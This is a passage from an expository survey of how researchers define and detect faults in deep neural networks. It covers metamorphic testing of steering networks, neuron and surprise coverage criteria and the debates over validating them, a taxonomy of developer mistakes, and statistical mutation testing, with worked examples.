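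In one experiment, disagreements did reveal a fault in the dictionary's sense. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on normal data and another on a copy with 30% of the 9s relabelled as 1s. They used DeepXplore to make images that the first model classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images that most resembled them. This correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The comparison was so informative because the experimenters knew that one training set was clean, but a team that suspects its own labels seldom has a clean copy.

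### Metamorphic relations

A tester with only one network can use a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how a program's output should change, if at all, when its input changes in a known way. T. Y. Chen and co-authors introduced the idea in 1998 for programs whose outputs are hard to check. A standard example is a program that calculates sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still run the program on 1 and on π − 1 and compare the results, because sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*. If the results differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a fault.

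If they match, the program may still be wrong. For example, a program that returned 0 for every angle would satisfy this relation. The tester can add other relations to catch such cases, but each one checks only part of the program's correctness.

The rule that a slightly altered image of a panda should still be labelled "panda" is also a metamorphic relation, and testers have since written similar rules for language models. The relation for sines is a theorem, so breaking it proves that something is wrong. A relation for images depends on someone's judgement that a certain change should not matter, so it can also break because that judgement was mistaken.

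### DeepTest and the steering angle

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied metamorphic relations to networks that steer cars. Tian's doctoral thesis, *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (2021), notes that DeepTest can test a single network, whereas DeepXplore's differential testing needs several.

DeepTest alters images from a car's front camera to imitate what the car might meet on the road. It can change the brightness or contrast, blur the picture, or add fog or rain. It can also shift, enlarge, slant or rotate the picture to imitate a different camera angle. It searches for combinations of these changes that raise neuron coverage. Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition, run by the online school Udacity, to predict a human driver's steering angle from the camera image.

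The simplest relation would require the network to give exactly the same angle before and after the change. Tian and colleagues rejected this as too strict, because a road scene usually has no single correct angle and a car can safely tolerate small variations. Almost any network will change its output slightly when it starts to rain, so an exact rule would report many false failures. A very loose rule would miss real failures.

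They therefore allowed the network some error, in proportion to the error it already made on unaltered images. Let *θ̂*ᵢ be the human driver's angle for image *i*, *θ*ₒᵢ the network's angle for the original image, and *θ*ₜᵢ its angle for the altered one. The network's mean squared error on *n* original images is

MSE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*θ̂*ᵢ − *θ*ₒᵢ)²,

and the altered image passes if

(*θ̂*ᵢ − *θ*ₜᵢ)² ≤ *λ* · MSE.

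The tester chooses *λ*. A higher value allows larger errors.

This formula compares the network's new angle with the human driver's angle, not with the network's earlier answer. That avoids a weakness of the concolic oracle, which can pass a wrong answer because it matches an earlier wrong answer. However, every seed needs a human label, and the tester must assume that the driver would have steered the same way in the altered scene.

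DeepTest reported thousands of erroneous behaviours across the three networks, many of which, according to Tian and colleagues, could lead to fatal crashes. The number of errors depends on *λ*, although changing *λ* does not change how a network behaves. Suppose a steering network has a mean squared error of 4 squared degrees on ordinary images, and its angles for five foggy images differ from the driver's by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 degrees. If *λ* is 1, the largest permitted squared error is 4, and four of the five images are failures. There are three failures if *λ* is 5, two if it is 10, and none if it is 25.

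The formula also allows larger errors from less accurate networks. Tian and colleagues measured mean squared errors of 0.05 for the network Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch, so at the same *λ*, Epoch's squared error can be twice as large as Rambo's before it counts as a failure. This makes some sense if a failure means that the weather made a network worse than usual, but less if it means that the car is in danger, since the road is equally wide for both networks. A limit based on how far a car can drift before leaving its lane would be easier to defend, though it would have to account for speed and the shape of the road.

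Tian and colleagues report that the images that broke the relation had a mean squared error of 0.41, against 0.035 for the corresponding originals, as evidence that it finds genuine errors. But the relation selects images because their error is large, so some gap was bound to appear.

Tian and colleagues also noticed that some changes alter the right answer. If the picture is rotated by 30 degrees, nobody can say automatically what the steering angle should be. They therefore reported failures only for a type and strength of change that satisfied

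|MSE(change) − MSE| ≤ *ε*,

where MSE(change) is the network's mean squared error on all the images altered in that way, and *ε* is another limit that the tester chooses. This removes changes that make the driver's angle a poor guide. But a network that steered badly in nearly every foggy image would also have a high error for fog, and the filter would then discard the fog tests, along with the failures that matter most. The error alone cannot show whether the right angle changed or the network simply failed.

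### Right answers for the wrong reason

In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to recognise snow. Such a classifier correctly answers "wolf" for a wolf in snow, and another network trained on the same pictures would probably give the same answer. Comparing the classifier's answer with the label or with the other network's answer would therefore not reveal the problem. Some researchers have proposed counting correct answers reached this way as failures too.

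A team led by a different Tian wrote two metamorphic relations for this purpose in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021). Both need a box around the object in the picture, and some image collections supply these boxes.

Under the first relation, covering the object with a plain colour should change the network's answer or lower its certainty, measured as the gap between the probability of its answer and that of the runner-up. If the network still answers "mouse" with at least the same certainty when the mouse is hidden, the answer apparently depended on something else. Under the second relation, covering everything except the object should leave the answer unchanged. Tian and colleagues tried black, grey and white in turn and called an answer unreliable if it broke the same relation with at least two of the three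 colours.

They applied the relations to the correct answers of 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Depending on the network, between 0.63% and 2.00% of the correct answers broke the first relation, and between 8.79% and 18.83% broke the second. The same two networks had the extreme results on both:

| Network | Accuracy | Correct answers that broke the rule for a hidden object | Correct answers that broke the rule for a hidden background |
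|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 70.3% | 0.63% | 18.83% |
| NASNetLarge | 82.7% | 2.00% | 8.79% |

NASNetLarge, the most accurate of the 18 networks, was the worst by the first relation and the best by the second, while MobileNet was the reverse. Both relations are supposed to detect reliance on the background, but they rank these two networks in opposite orders, so at least one of them must also be measuring something else.

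Two graduate students checked a sample of the unreliable answers by hand and confirmed 64.1% of those for the first relation and 96.4% for the second. Most of the false alarms for the first relation came from pictures that contained several of the same object, only one of which had a box. The students checked only whether the object had really disappeared from the altered picture or remained in it. They could not check what the network had used to reach its original answer, so the percentages don't measure that.

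The main objection is that a photograph with a large blank area is unlike anything the network saw in training. Tian and colleagues say that they wanted extreme cases, not realism. But a network that recognises a mouse by its shape might still fail when the area around the mouse is blank. They also found that answers were more often unreliable when the object was small, and suspected that the network then relies on the background. But covering the background of a small object blanks out most of the picture, so the same result would appear if the blank area itself caused the failures. The number of answers flagged also depends on how many colours are used. For one network, VGG16, the second relation flagged 5,394 correct answers with three colours and 6,612 with fifteen, or 23% more. Tian and colleagues concluded that three colours were enough because the two sets of verdicts were strongly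 correlated. That is reasonable for finding suspicious answers but less so for counting failures.

Some evidence suggests that answers that break the second relation are less reliable. When Tian and colleagues applied it to both right and wrong answers, the networks were correct on 41% to 49% of the images that broke it, compared with 82% to 88% of the rest. This could be because answers based on the background are often wrong. It could also be because the relation mainly detects answers that the network gave with little certainty, which almost any disturbance can change.

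Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022), in *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, kept the usual metamorphic check on the network's answer and added a second check on whether the network still used the same parts of the image. In their leading example, a network recognises a hummingbird by its head and body. After the photograph is rotated, the network still answers "hummingbird", but now because of a flower with a similar outline. An ordinary metamorphic test would pass the network, but Yuan and colleagues call this a hidden defect.

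To find out which parts a network uses, they applied DeepLIFT, an existing method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to an answer. They kept the pixels with high scores, merged neighbouring ones into regions and removed isolated specks. If *D* is the area covered by these regions in the original image and *D*′ the area in the altered one, the overlap is

|*D* ∩ *D*′| / |*D* ∪ *D*′|,

which is the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers. It ranges from 0 to 1. For a rotated image, they first rotate the regions back. The test fails if the label changes or if the overlap falls below a threshold, which they set with the help of human judges.

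This oracle depends on whether the regions show what the network used. Yuan and colleagues tested this on ten networks. When they hid everything except the regions, the network's answer stayed the same in about 96% to 98% of cases. When they hid only the regions, the answer changed in 92% to 100% of cases. Raw DeepLIFT scores did much worse, at around 50% on both checks. The regions therefore seem to capture what the network used, although these checks again rely on partly blanked images.

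Yuan and colleagues concluded that ordinary metamorphic tests miss a considerable number of defects. Here too, the number depends on a threshold. Some pairs of images that got the same answer had no overlap, and others matched perfectly. Yuan and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the network went wrong on the pairs in between.

They also concede that their oracle may be "a bit too strong". An ambulance has wheels, a siren and a cross, and a network that stops using the cross after a change in brightness may still be relying on good evidence. They reply that other systems, such as those that track objects for a self-driving car, often reuse a classifier's internal features, so losing a feature could matter there even if the label stays the same. That seems fair for a network that someone plans to reuse. But if a network only has to name the picture, switching from the siren to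 the cross when glare hides the siren is sensible. The hummingbird is a better example, because a flower is not evidence of a bird.

In the dictionary's terms, even the hummingbird answer is not a failure, since "hummingbird" is the output anyone would require. It is better described as evidence of a fault. The shop's wrong comparison also gives the right delivery charge for a £60 order, but a programmer can see from the code that it will go wrong at £50. Yuan and colleagues similarly argue that a network which relies on the flower will eventually misread real photographs of hummingbirds. A tester has to find such photographs to confirm this, whereas the programmer only has to read the code.

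## 2018 to 2026: Test adequacy criteria and the failures used to validate them

DeepXplore and DeepTest both favoured test images that raised neuron coverage, on the theory that a test set is more thorough if it activates more of the network. If the theory holds, a tester can judge a test set before it reveals any failures, as programmers do with statement coverage. To check the theory, researchers had to count failures, and their conclusions depend partly on which failures they counted.

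### Neuron coverage

Let *N* be the set of neurons in a network and *T* a set of tests. Let *out*(*n*, *x*) be the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, scaled so that outputs in each layer run from 0 to 1. Neuron coverage at the threshold *t* is

NC(*T*, *t*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : *out*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|,

where the upright bars stand for the number of neurons in a set. Suppose a network has six neurons in one layer, and two tests produce these outputs:

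| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Test B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both tests activate neurons 1 and 5, so coverage is 2/6, or 33%, and test B adds no coverage beyond test A. At 0.25, test A also activates neuron 3 and test B also activates neuron 2, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. At 0, coverage is 5/6, or 83%.

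The threshold matters just as much in real networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of unaltered test images on eight networks. Coverage averaged 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

Neuron coverage also lacks the justification that statement coverage has, which is that a test cannot reveal a fault in a statement it never runs. A network uses all its neurons on every input, and a neuron with an output of 0.4 still affects the answer even if the threshold is higher, so a test can reveal a fault without pushing a neuron over the threshold. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether neuron coverage is useful.

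### Finer measures

Neuron coverage treats outputs of 0.6 and 1.0 alike if the threshold is 0.5. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed several criteria that make finer distinctions. For one of these, *k*-multisection neuron coverage, they recorded each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data and divided that range into *k* equal sections. The coverage is the share of these sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 1 in training and *k* is 4, outputs of 0.6 and 1.0 reach two of its four sections. In their experiments, *k* was 1,000 or 10,000.

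Neuron boundary coverage is the share of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that the tests reach. Each neuron has two such regions, one above its highest training output and one below its lowest. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions. Top-*k* neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test.

In 2019, Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed surprise adequacy, which measures how much a network's internal activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training data. One version estimates how rare the pattern of neuron outputs is among training inputs of the class that the network predicts. Another finds the training input of that class nearest to the test input, then compares the distance between the two with the distance from that training input to the nearest one of a different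 class. Surprise coverage turns these values into a criterion by dividing the range between a lower and an upper limit into sections and measuring the share of sections that the tests reach. The upper limit is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple given to a network that reads traffic signs.

### Checking a criterion against failures

Researchers can check a test adequacy criterion for ordinary code on programs whose faults they already know. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026) that researchers still lacked a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks. Most early studies used adversarial examples instead. Kim and colleagues say this is because adversarial examples had been known for longer than other kinds of fault and were widely seen as a serious threat.

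Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of the 10,000 MNIST test images on three digit classifiers, then added 10,000 adversarial images and measured it again. On LeNet-4, one of the classifiers, the images from one attack raised the share of sections covered from 39.7% to 52.3%, and neuron boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a higher chance of detecting defects.

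One problem with this experiment is that it doubled the number of tests. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), Chen, Yan and colleagues repeated it with a control on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their initial 5,000 photographs covered 58.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs raised it to 64.50%. On this network, the increase evidently did not depend on the new images being adversarial.

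The experiment also does not establish whether images that reach new parts of a network tend to reveal failures, which is what a tester needs to know. It shows only the converse, that adversarial images reach new parts of a network.

Even in a larger experiment, researchers would first need to define a fault. If they count adversarial examples as faults, they may favour a criterion that detects the unusual neuron outputs that attacks produce. That criterion might not help them find the 200 ordinary images that the hypothetical digit classifier misread.

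### Does higher coverage find more adversarial examples?

Even for adversarial examples, coverage did badly in larger studies. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained a separate copy on the images from each method, for a total of 100 networks. They then measured each network's coverage on the standard test images and compared it with the network's robustness. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer.

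Neuron coverage had correlations of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER robustness score, on a scale from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (both always rise together). Of the eight criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage had a positive correlation with robustness, and it was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

This part of the study compares different networks on the same images and shows that those with more active neurons are not generally more robust. Testers usually want to compare different test sets on one network, so the retraining results are more relevant to them. For every criterion, Dong and colleagues found no relation between how much the added adversarial images raised coverage and how robust the retrained networks became. If coverage were a good guide, the images that raised it most should have made the networks most robust.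 Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining differs from repairing ordinary code because it may effectively produce a new network.

Harel-Canada and colleagues compared test sets on the same network. They started with two existing attacks that alter images to change a network's answer, and added a term that rewards evenly spread activity within a layer, so that the altered images would also activate more neurons. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. Their eight networks read digits, classified photographs or steered cars. They treated the share of altered images that a network got wrong as the defect detection rate.

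The study examined 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Neuron coverage correlated strongly and positively with defect detection in only two of them, and negatively in 33. Those two correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same digit classifier under the same attack. With the same thresholds under the other attack, its correlations were −0.16 and −0.10.

Harel-Canada and colleagues say in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected. That claim is stronger than these figures support, since they vary in sign from one network to the next and are often weak. The evidence that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that they found a lack of correlation and do not consider neuron coverage useless.

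The design of the experiment also makes some loss of effectiveness likely, because an attack optimized for two goals will usually do less well at each. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images when the extra term had no weight, and on 35% when it had the most. This is a good reason not to add coverage as a goal to an attack, but it is weaker evidence about test sets that reach high coverage in some other way.

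Higher coverage also tended to come with less realistic images. Of 64 correlations between coverage and automatic realism scores, 44 were negative and only one was strong and positive. Some of the extra coverage may therefore come from images that no longer fit any label.

Also in 2020, Yan and co-authors compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided test generator, with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. DeepHunter found fewer failures, and retraining on its images improved robustness less. Raising coverage further did not reliably improve the retrained networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work on four datasets and nine networks and confirmed these conclusions. Yang, Shi and colleagues also divided DeepHunter's images into those that had raised coverage and those that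 had not, and found that neither group gave significantly better results in retraining.

The two programs found different failures, however, and retraining on images from one did not repair the failures found by the other. Yan and co-authors had suggested that this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur pictures and the gradient attack cannot. Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to the kind of pixel-value changes the attack makes, and retraining on the attack's images still did not repair DeepHunter's failures. The attack found more failures in total, but using it alone would apparently leave DeepHunter's failures in place.

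### Adversarial and natural errors

Chen and colleagues tested whether the assessment of a criterion depends on the kind of failure used to validate it. They used nine networks, which classified images, steered cars or recognised spoken words. They assessed seven criteria: neuron coverage, four from DeepGauge and two forms of surprise coverage. To remove the effect of test set size, they compared only sets of equal size. For each network and attack, they made 500 sets of 1,000 inputs that mixed natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They made another 500 sets per network from natural inputs alone. For each criterion, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of inputs that the network got wrong.

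In the mixed sets, the criteria based on neuron activity generally did badly. Surprise coverage based on rarity did much better, and its correlation with the error rate was positive and at least moderate on five of the nine networks. The table gives the correlations for those five. Where Chen and colleagues used several attacks, the table shows results for the fast gradient sign method for images and covered patches for steering.

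| Network and task | Natural and adversarial inputs | Natural inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-20, photographs | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| Dave, steering | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Chauffeur, steering | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Researchers would judge this criterion very good for these networks if they counted only adversarial failures, but almost useless if they counted natural errors. With natural inputs alone, none of the seven criteria had even a moderate positive correlation on any network, and about three-quarters of the correlations were statistically insignificant.

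Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small number of natural errors. LeNet-5 is right on 98.68% of its test images, so a random set of 1,000 contains only about 13 errors, and the sets hardly differ. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlations were also near zero for a network that misclassified 29% of its photographs.

How the test sets were built may matter more. When every set is a random sample of natural inputs, error rates differ only by chance. For the network with 29% errors, most sets of 1,000 would have error rates between about 26% and 31%. In the mixed sets, the adversarial share could be anything from none to all, so the error rates varied far more. The natural test was therefore much harder for any criterion to pass. A fairer comparison would use natural test sets chosen to have very different error rates. Without that comparison, the results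 show that success with adversarial inputs is poor evidence of success with natural ones, but they don't show that the criteria are unrelated to natural errors.

Surprise coverage also depends heavily on its upper limit. Chen and colleagues had set this to the highest surprise value of any input. When they lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of inputs, coverage's correlation with the share of adversarial inputs fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5, and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. Presumably many of the excluded inputs were adversarial. Chen and colleagues found no guidance on how to choose the limit for a new network.

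### Neural Coverage and its critics

In 2023, the three researchers behind the hummingbird oracle, Yuan, Pang and Wang, proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), a criterion with no threshold to set. It measures how widely neuron outputs vary over a test set and how they vary together. If *cov*(*i*, *j*) is the covariance between the outputs of neurons *i* and *j*, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together, the score for a layer with *m* neurons is

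NLC(layer) = (1/*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*cov*(*i*, *j*)|.

A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

Because the criteria score test sets on different scales, Yuan and co-authors compared rankings rather than raw scores. They decided in advance how certain test sets should rank, then checked which criteria ranked them that way. A set of 10,000 real images should score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images, because it is more diverse. A set of successful adversarial examples should score higher than the real images, because it reveals more faults. The real images should score higher than a set made by using an attack to alter 1,000 of them without changing the network's answers. They reported that only NLC got this last comparison right.

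Kim and colleagues dispute both the formula and these rankings. Two of the five, Kim and Yoo, also developed surprise adequacy, a rival criterion, but their main objections are easy to check. One is that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

Yuan and co-authors had anticipated this, and updated the score only when a new test raised it. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests are ignored, but if 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42%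 below it on ImageNet. Differences of that size could reverse a close comparison between two test sets.

Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the score in every case, although Yuan and co-authors had designed NLC to reflect every layer. Another objection is that the score has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and co-authors had argued in their original paper that coverage of networks is not directly comparable to coverage of ordinary code, and that developers should simply try to raise the score. Kim and colleagues accept that a test generator could be guided by trying to raise a score, except for the problem that the score can fall. They also think the part of the 2023 study that used NLC to guide test generation was properly designed.

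The dispute over rankings is more directly relevant to what counts as a fault. Kim and colleagues argue that images altered without changing the network's answers are not necessarily weak tests, because the alterations can move them closer to the point where the answer would change. They made 101 mutants, copies of a network with deliberate faults, and counted how many they could distinguish from the original using each set of images. They detected 44 with the real images and 46 with the altered ones. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, and Kim and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but the result casts doubt on a ranking that assumes the real images must be better.

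They also reject the assumption that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage because it reveals more failures. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less of the program than a large set of passing tests. This seems right, but if a good criterion can give a low score to a test set full of failures, it is less clear what evidence would count against the criterion. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing nested test sets, each containing the previous one, and measuring how a criterion's score changes as the sets detect more real or planted faults. Adding tests can never reduce the number of faults a set detects, so each set is at least as strong as the one before it.

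### Searching directly for mispredictions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that coverage is the wrong goal for testing networks. In their view, testing a classifier already has a well-defined purpose, which is to find inputs that it misclassifies. Coverage makes sense for ordinary programs because many kinds of bugs can occur anywhere in complicated code. A classifier performs a few kinds of arithmetic and picks the category with the largest number, so a tester can specify exactly what a failure looks like and search for it. Wang and colleagues compare this search to directed software testing, in which a tool looks for one specific kind of bug.

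One of their measures is the margin score. If *f*ⱼ(*x*′) is the number that the network gives to category *j* for an altered image *x*′, and *i* is the correct category, the score is

max over *j* ≠ *i* of (*f*ⱼ(*x*′) − *f*ᵢ(*x*′)).

Suppose a network gives an altered image of a 4 a score of 5.0 for "4" and 4.8 for "9", its next choice. The margin, the highest wrong score minus the correct one, is −0.2, so a slightly larger change might produce an error. With scores of 7.0 and 2.0, the margin would be −5.0, and the tester would do better to work on another image. A positive margin means the network has misclassified the image. A second measure uses the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

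Wang and colleagues also estimate both scores without running the network on every altered image. They calculate how each score changes with each pixel of the original and extrapolate. This works for small changes but not for rotations, which can change many pixels by a large amount. They report that, in tests on four datasets and three types of network, their measures consistently found misclassifications better than diversity measures did. For small changes, the inputs that the diversity measures ranked highest hardly ever caused errors.

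The margin score has a built-in advantage in such a comparison. Once the network has run on an image with a known label, the margin is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, so ranking by margin must put the misclassified images first. The estimated scores are more interesting because they predict errors before the network has run. The exact margin is still useful for choosing which near misses to alter further.

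If a failure is a misprediction and more failures are better, the case for directed testing is strong. A program can search for mispredictions directly, while coverage is at best an indirect way to find them, which may also explain why the gradient attack found more failures than DeepHunter. But a tester might also want tests that reveal different problems, as advocates of diversity do. Maximising mispredictions alone would favour the hypothetical generator that found 150 barred 7s over the one that found 40 varied errors. However, later work found that coverage does not track groups of related failures well either.

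The goal is also less well defined for networks that do not choose between categories. Harel-Canada and colleagues applied their defect detection rate to steering by dividing the range from −25 to 25 degrees into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and counting an output as correct if it fell in the same interval as the driver's angle. An output of 1.1 degrees is therefore counted as wrong when the driver steered at 0.9, because a boundary lies at 1, while an output of 0.9 is counted as correct when the driver steered at −0.9, although the error is nine times as large.

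Testers have to make a similar decision for networks that outline objects in a picture. They usually score an outline by its overlap with the correct one, using the same ratio as the hummingbird oracle. In a study of such networks, Yoo's group treated an overlap below 0.5 as a bug. If a pedestrian occupies 1,000 pixels, an outline that covers 490 of them and nothing else is a bug under this rule, but one that covers 510 is not. If the limit were 0.7, both outlines would be bugs, and a criterion validated against the 0.5 limit would have to be checked again.

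## 2018 to 2026: A fault as a mistake made while building the network

A misprediction, a disagreement or a broken rule shows that a network failed, but not why. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), Nargiz Humbatova and co-authors instead asked what mistakes people make when they build networks. They define a network as having a fault if it is inadequate for its task because somebody made a mistake while developing or training it.

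The taxonomy of mistakes is based on 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, who described further mistakes. Another 21 developers then answered questions about it. For 13 of its 15 categories, at least half of these developers had met such a fault themselves.

A developer may choose the wrong loss function, the formula for the number that training tries to reduce. If the formula is suited to predicting house prices, training can reduce the number without making the network much better at recognising digits. The learning rate controls how far each batch of images shifts the weights. If the developer sets it too high, the weights keep jumping past good values, and if it is too low, they hardly move. A developer may also forget preprocessing, for instance by giving the network pixel values from 0 to 255 when the rest of the program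 assumes values from 0 to 1.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) sorted 86 real faults by this taxonomy. Hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, accounted for 34. Activation functions, which turn a neuron's input into its output, accounted for 33. Wrong loss functions and poor training data accounted for 20 each, and missing preprocessing for 12. The counts for all categories add up to 151 because one faulty program often contained several mistakes. They do not show how common each mistake is in practice, since the study included only faults that the researchers could reproduce and that did not simply crash the program.

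This definition restores the chain from error to fault to failure seen in the example of the shop's delivery charge. Suppose the digit classifier's developers wrote a loading script that discards half of the 7s. Their mistake is the error, the line that discards the 7s is the fault, and the misclassified 7s are failures. The developers can correct the line, retrain the network and check whether it classifies 7s more accurately. The line counts as one fault, whether it caused five of the 200 mispredictions or 150.

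If the corrected classifier still makes 160 mispredictions but nobody made another mistake while building it, it has no faults under this definition. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what to fix, but it may not reassure someone whose handwriting the classifier misreads. It is also unclear whether a steering network has a fault if it fails in fog because its training images show only clear weather. The answer depends on whether a competent developer should have collected images taken in fog.

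Judging something "inadequate" also requires a standard, so researchers usually compare the faulty network with a repaired version. For 19 of their faults, all in the training data, Ahmed and colleagues had no definitive clean copy. They tried every relevant cleaning method and treated the version that gave the best network as the repaired one, so a better cleaning method would have changed what counted as correct.

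### Planting mistakes on purpose

Researchers need many known faults to evaluate a testing method, and real ones are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only about 3% of the relevant GitHub issues and Stack Overflow posts were reproducible. The usual substitute is the mutant, a copy with a fault put in on purpose.

In ordinary mutation testing, a tool creates a mutant by making a small change to a program, such as turning the shop's "at least 50" into "greater than 50". A test kills the mutant if the original program passes and the mutant fails. Only an order of exactly £50 kills this one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test set kills, excluding any that always behave like the original. The method assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble their mistakes. It also assumes that tests that catch simple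 faults catch most complex faults as well, a hypothesis called the coupling effect.

In 2018, two teams separately adapted mutation testing to neural networks, in tools called DeepMutation and MuNN. A tool makes a pre-training mutant by altering the data or the training program and then training a new network. It makes a post-training mutant by altering a finished network, for example by adding noise to its weights or setting a neuron's output to zero. Humbatova, Gunel Jahangirova and Tonella based a later pre-training tool, DeepCrime (2021), on studies of real faults. DeepCrime can, for example, relabel part of the training data, lower the learning rate or replace the loss function.

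### When a test set kills a mutant

Training involves chance, so two runs of the same correct program produce networks that misclassify different images. Under one of DeepMutation's rules, a test set kills a mutant if the mutant fails even one test that the original passes. By that rule, a test set would probably also kill a second run of the original program.

In 2020, Jahangirova and Tonella proposed a statistical rule, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, restate as follows. The tester trains the original and the mutant several times each and measures every network's accuracy on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if

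*p* < *α* and *d* ≥ *β*.

Here *p* is the probability of a gap in accuracy at least this large if the mutation made no difference. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the gap between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread among runs. In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues calculated *p* with a *t*-test, a standard comparison of two averages, and set *α* to 0.05 and *β* to 0.2.

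The table gives an invented example with five runs of each program. It shows how many images each network classified correctly, first out of 1,000 and then after the tester added another 1,000.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,000 images | 981 | 979 | 980 | 982 | 978 | 980 |
| Mutant, 1,000 images | 978 | 975 | 977 | 979 | 976 | 977 |
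| Original, 2,000 images | 1,956 | 1,964 | 1,960 | 1,963 | 1,957 | 1,960 |
| Mutant, 2,000 images | 1,961 | 1,953 | 1,957 | 1,954 | 1,960 | 1,957 |

With 1,000 images, the averages differ by 3 and the typical spread is about 1.6, so *d* is 1.9 and *p* is 0.017. The tests kill the mutant. With 2,000 images, the averages still differ by 3, but the typical spread is about 3.5, so *d* is 0.85 and *p* is 0.22. The larger test set does not kill the mutant, although it contains every image from the smaller one.

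Kim and colleagues found the same effect in a real network. They trained 20 copies each of a digit classifier and a mutant with a different batch size, then tested them on growing sets of images. A set of 800 images killed the mutant but a set of 900 did not, so adding tests could lower the score, as with Neural Coverage.

They explain that new tests can dilute the difference if both programs get them right or both get them wrong. Dilution alone is not enough, because if every run classified all the new images correctly, the gap in accuracy and the spread among runs would shrink by the same factor, leaving *p* and *d* unchanged. The new images must also add variation between runs that is unrelated to the mutation, as they do in the table.

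The repair that Kim and colleagues propose is to apply the statistics to one image at a time, using Fisher's exact test. Suppose 17 of 20 original networks and 11 of 20 mutant networks classify an image correctly. If the mutation made no difference, the probability of exactly this split, given 28 correct answers among 40 networks, would be

(20 choose 17) × (20 choose 11) / (40 choose 28) = 0.034,

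where "20 choose 17" is the number of ways to pick 17 things out of 20. Adding every split that is no more likely than this one gives *p* = 0.082, so the image does not kill the mutant. If 18 of the original networks had been right, *p* would be 0.031 and the image would kill it. A test set kills a mutant if at least one of its images does. Since adding images cannot change the result for an image already in the set, it can never undo a kill.

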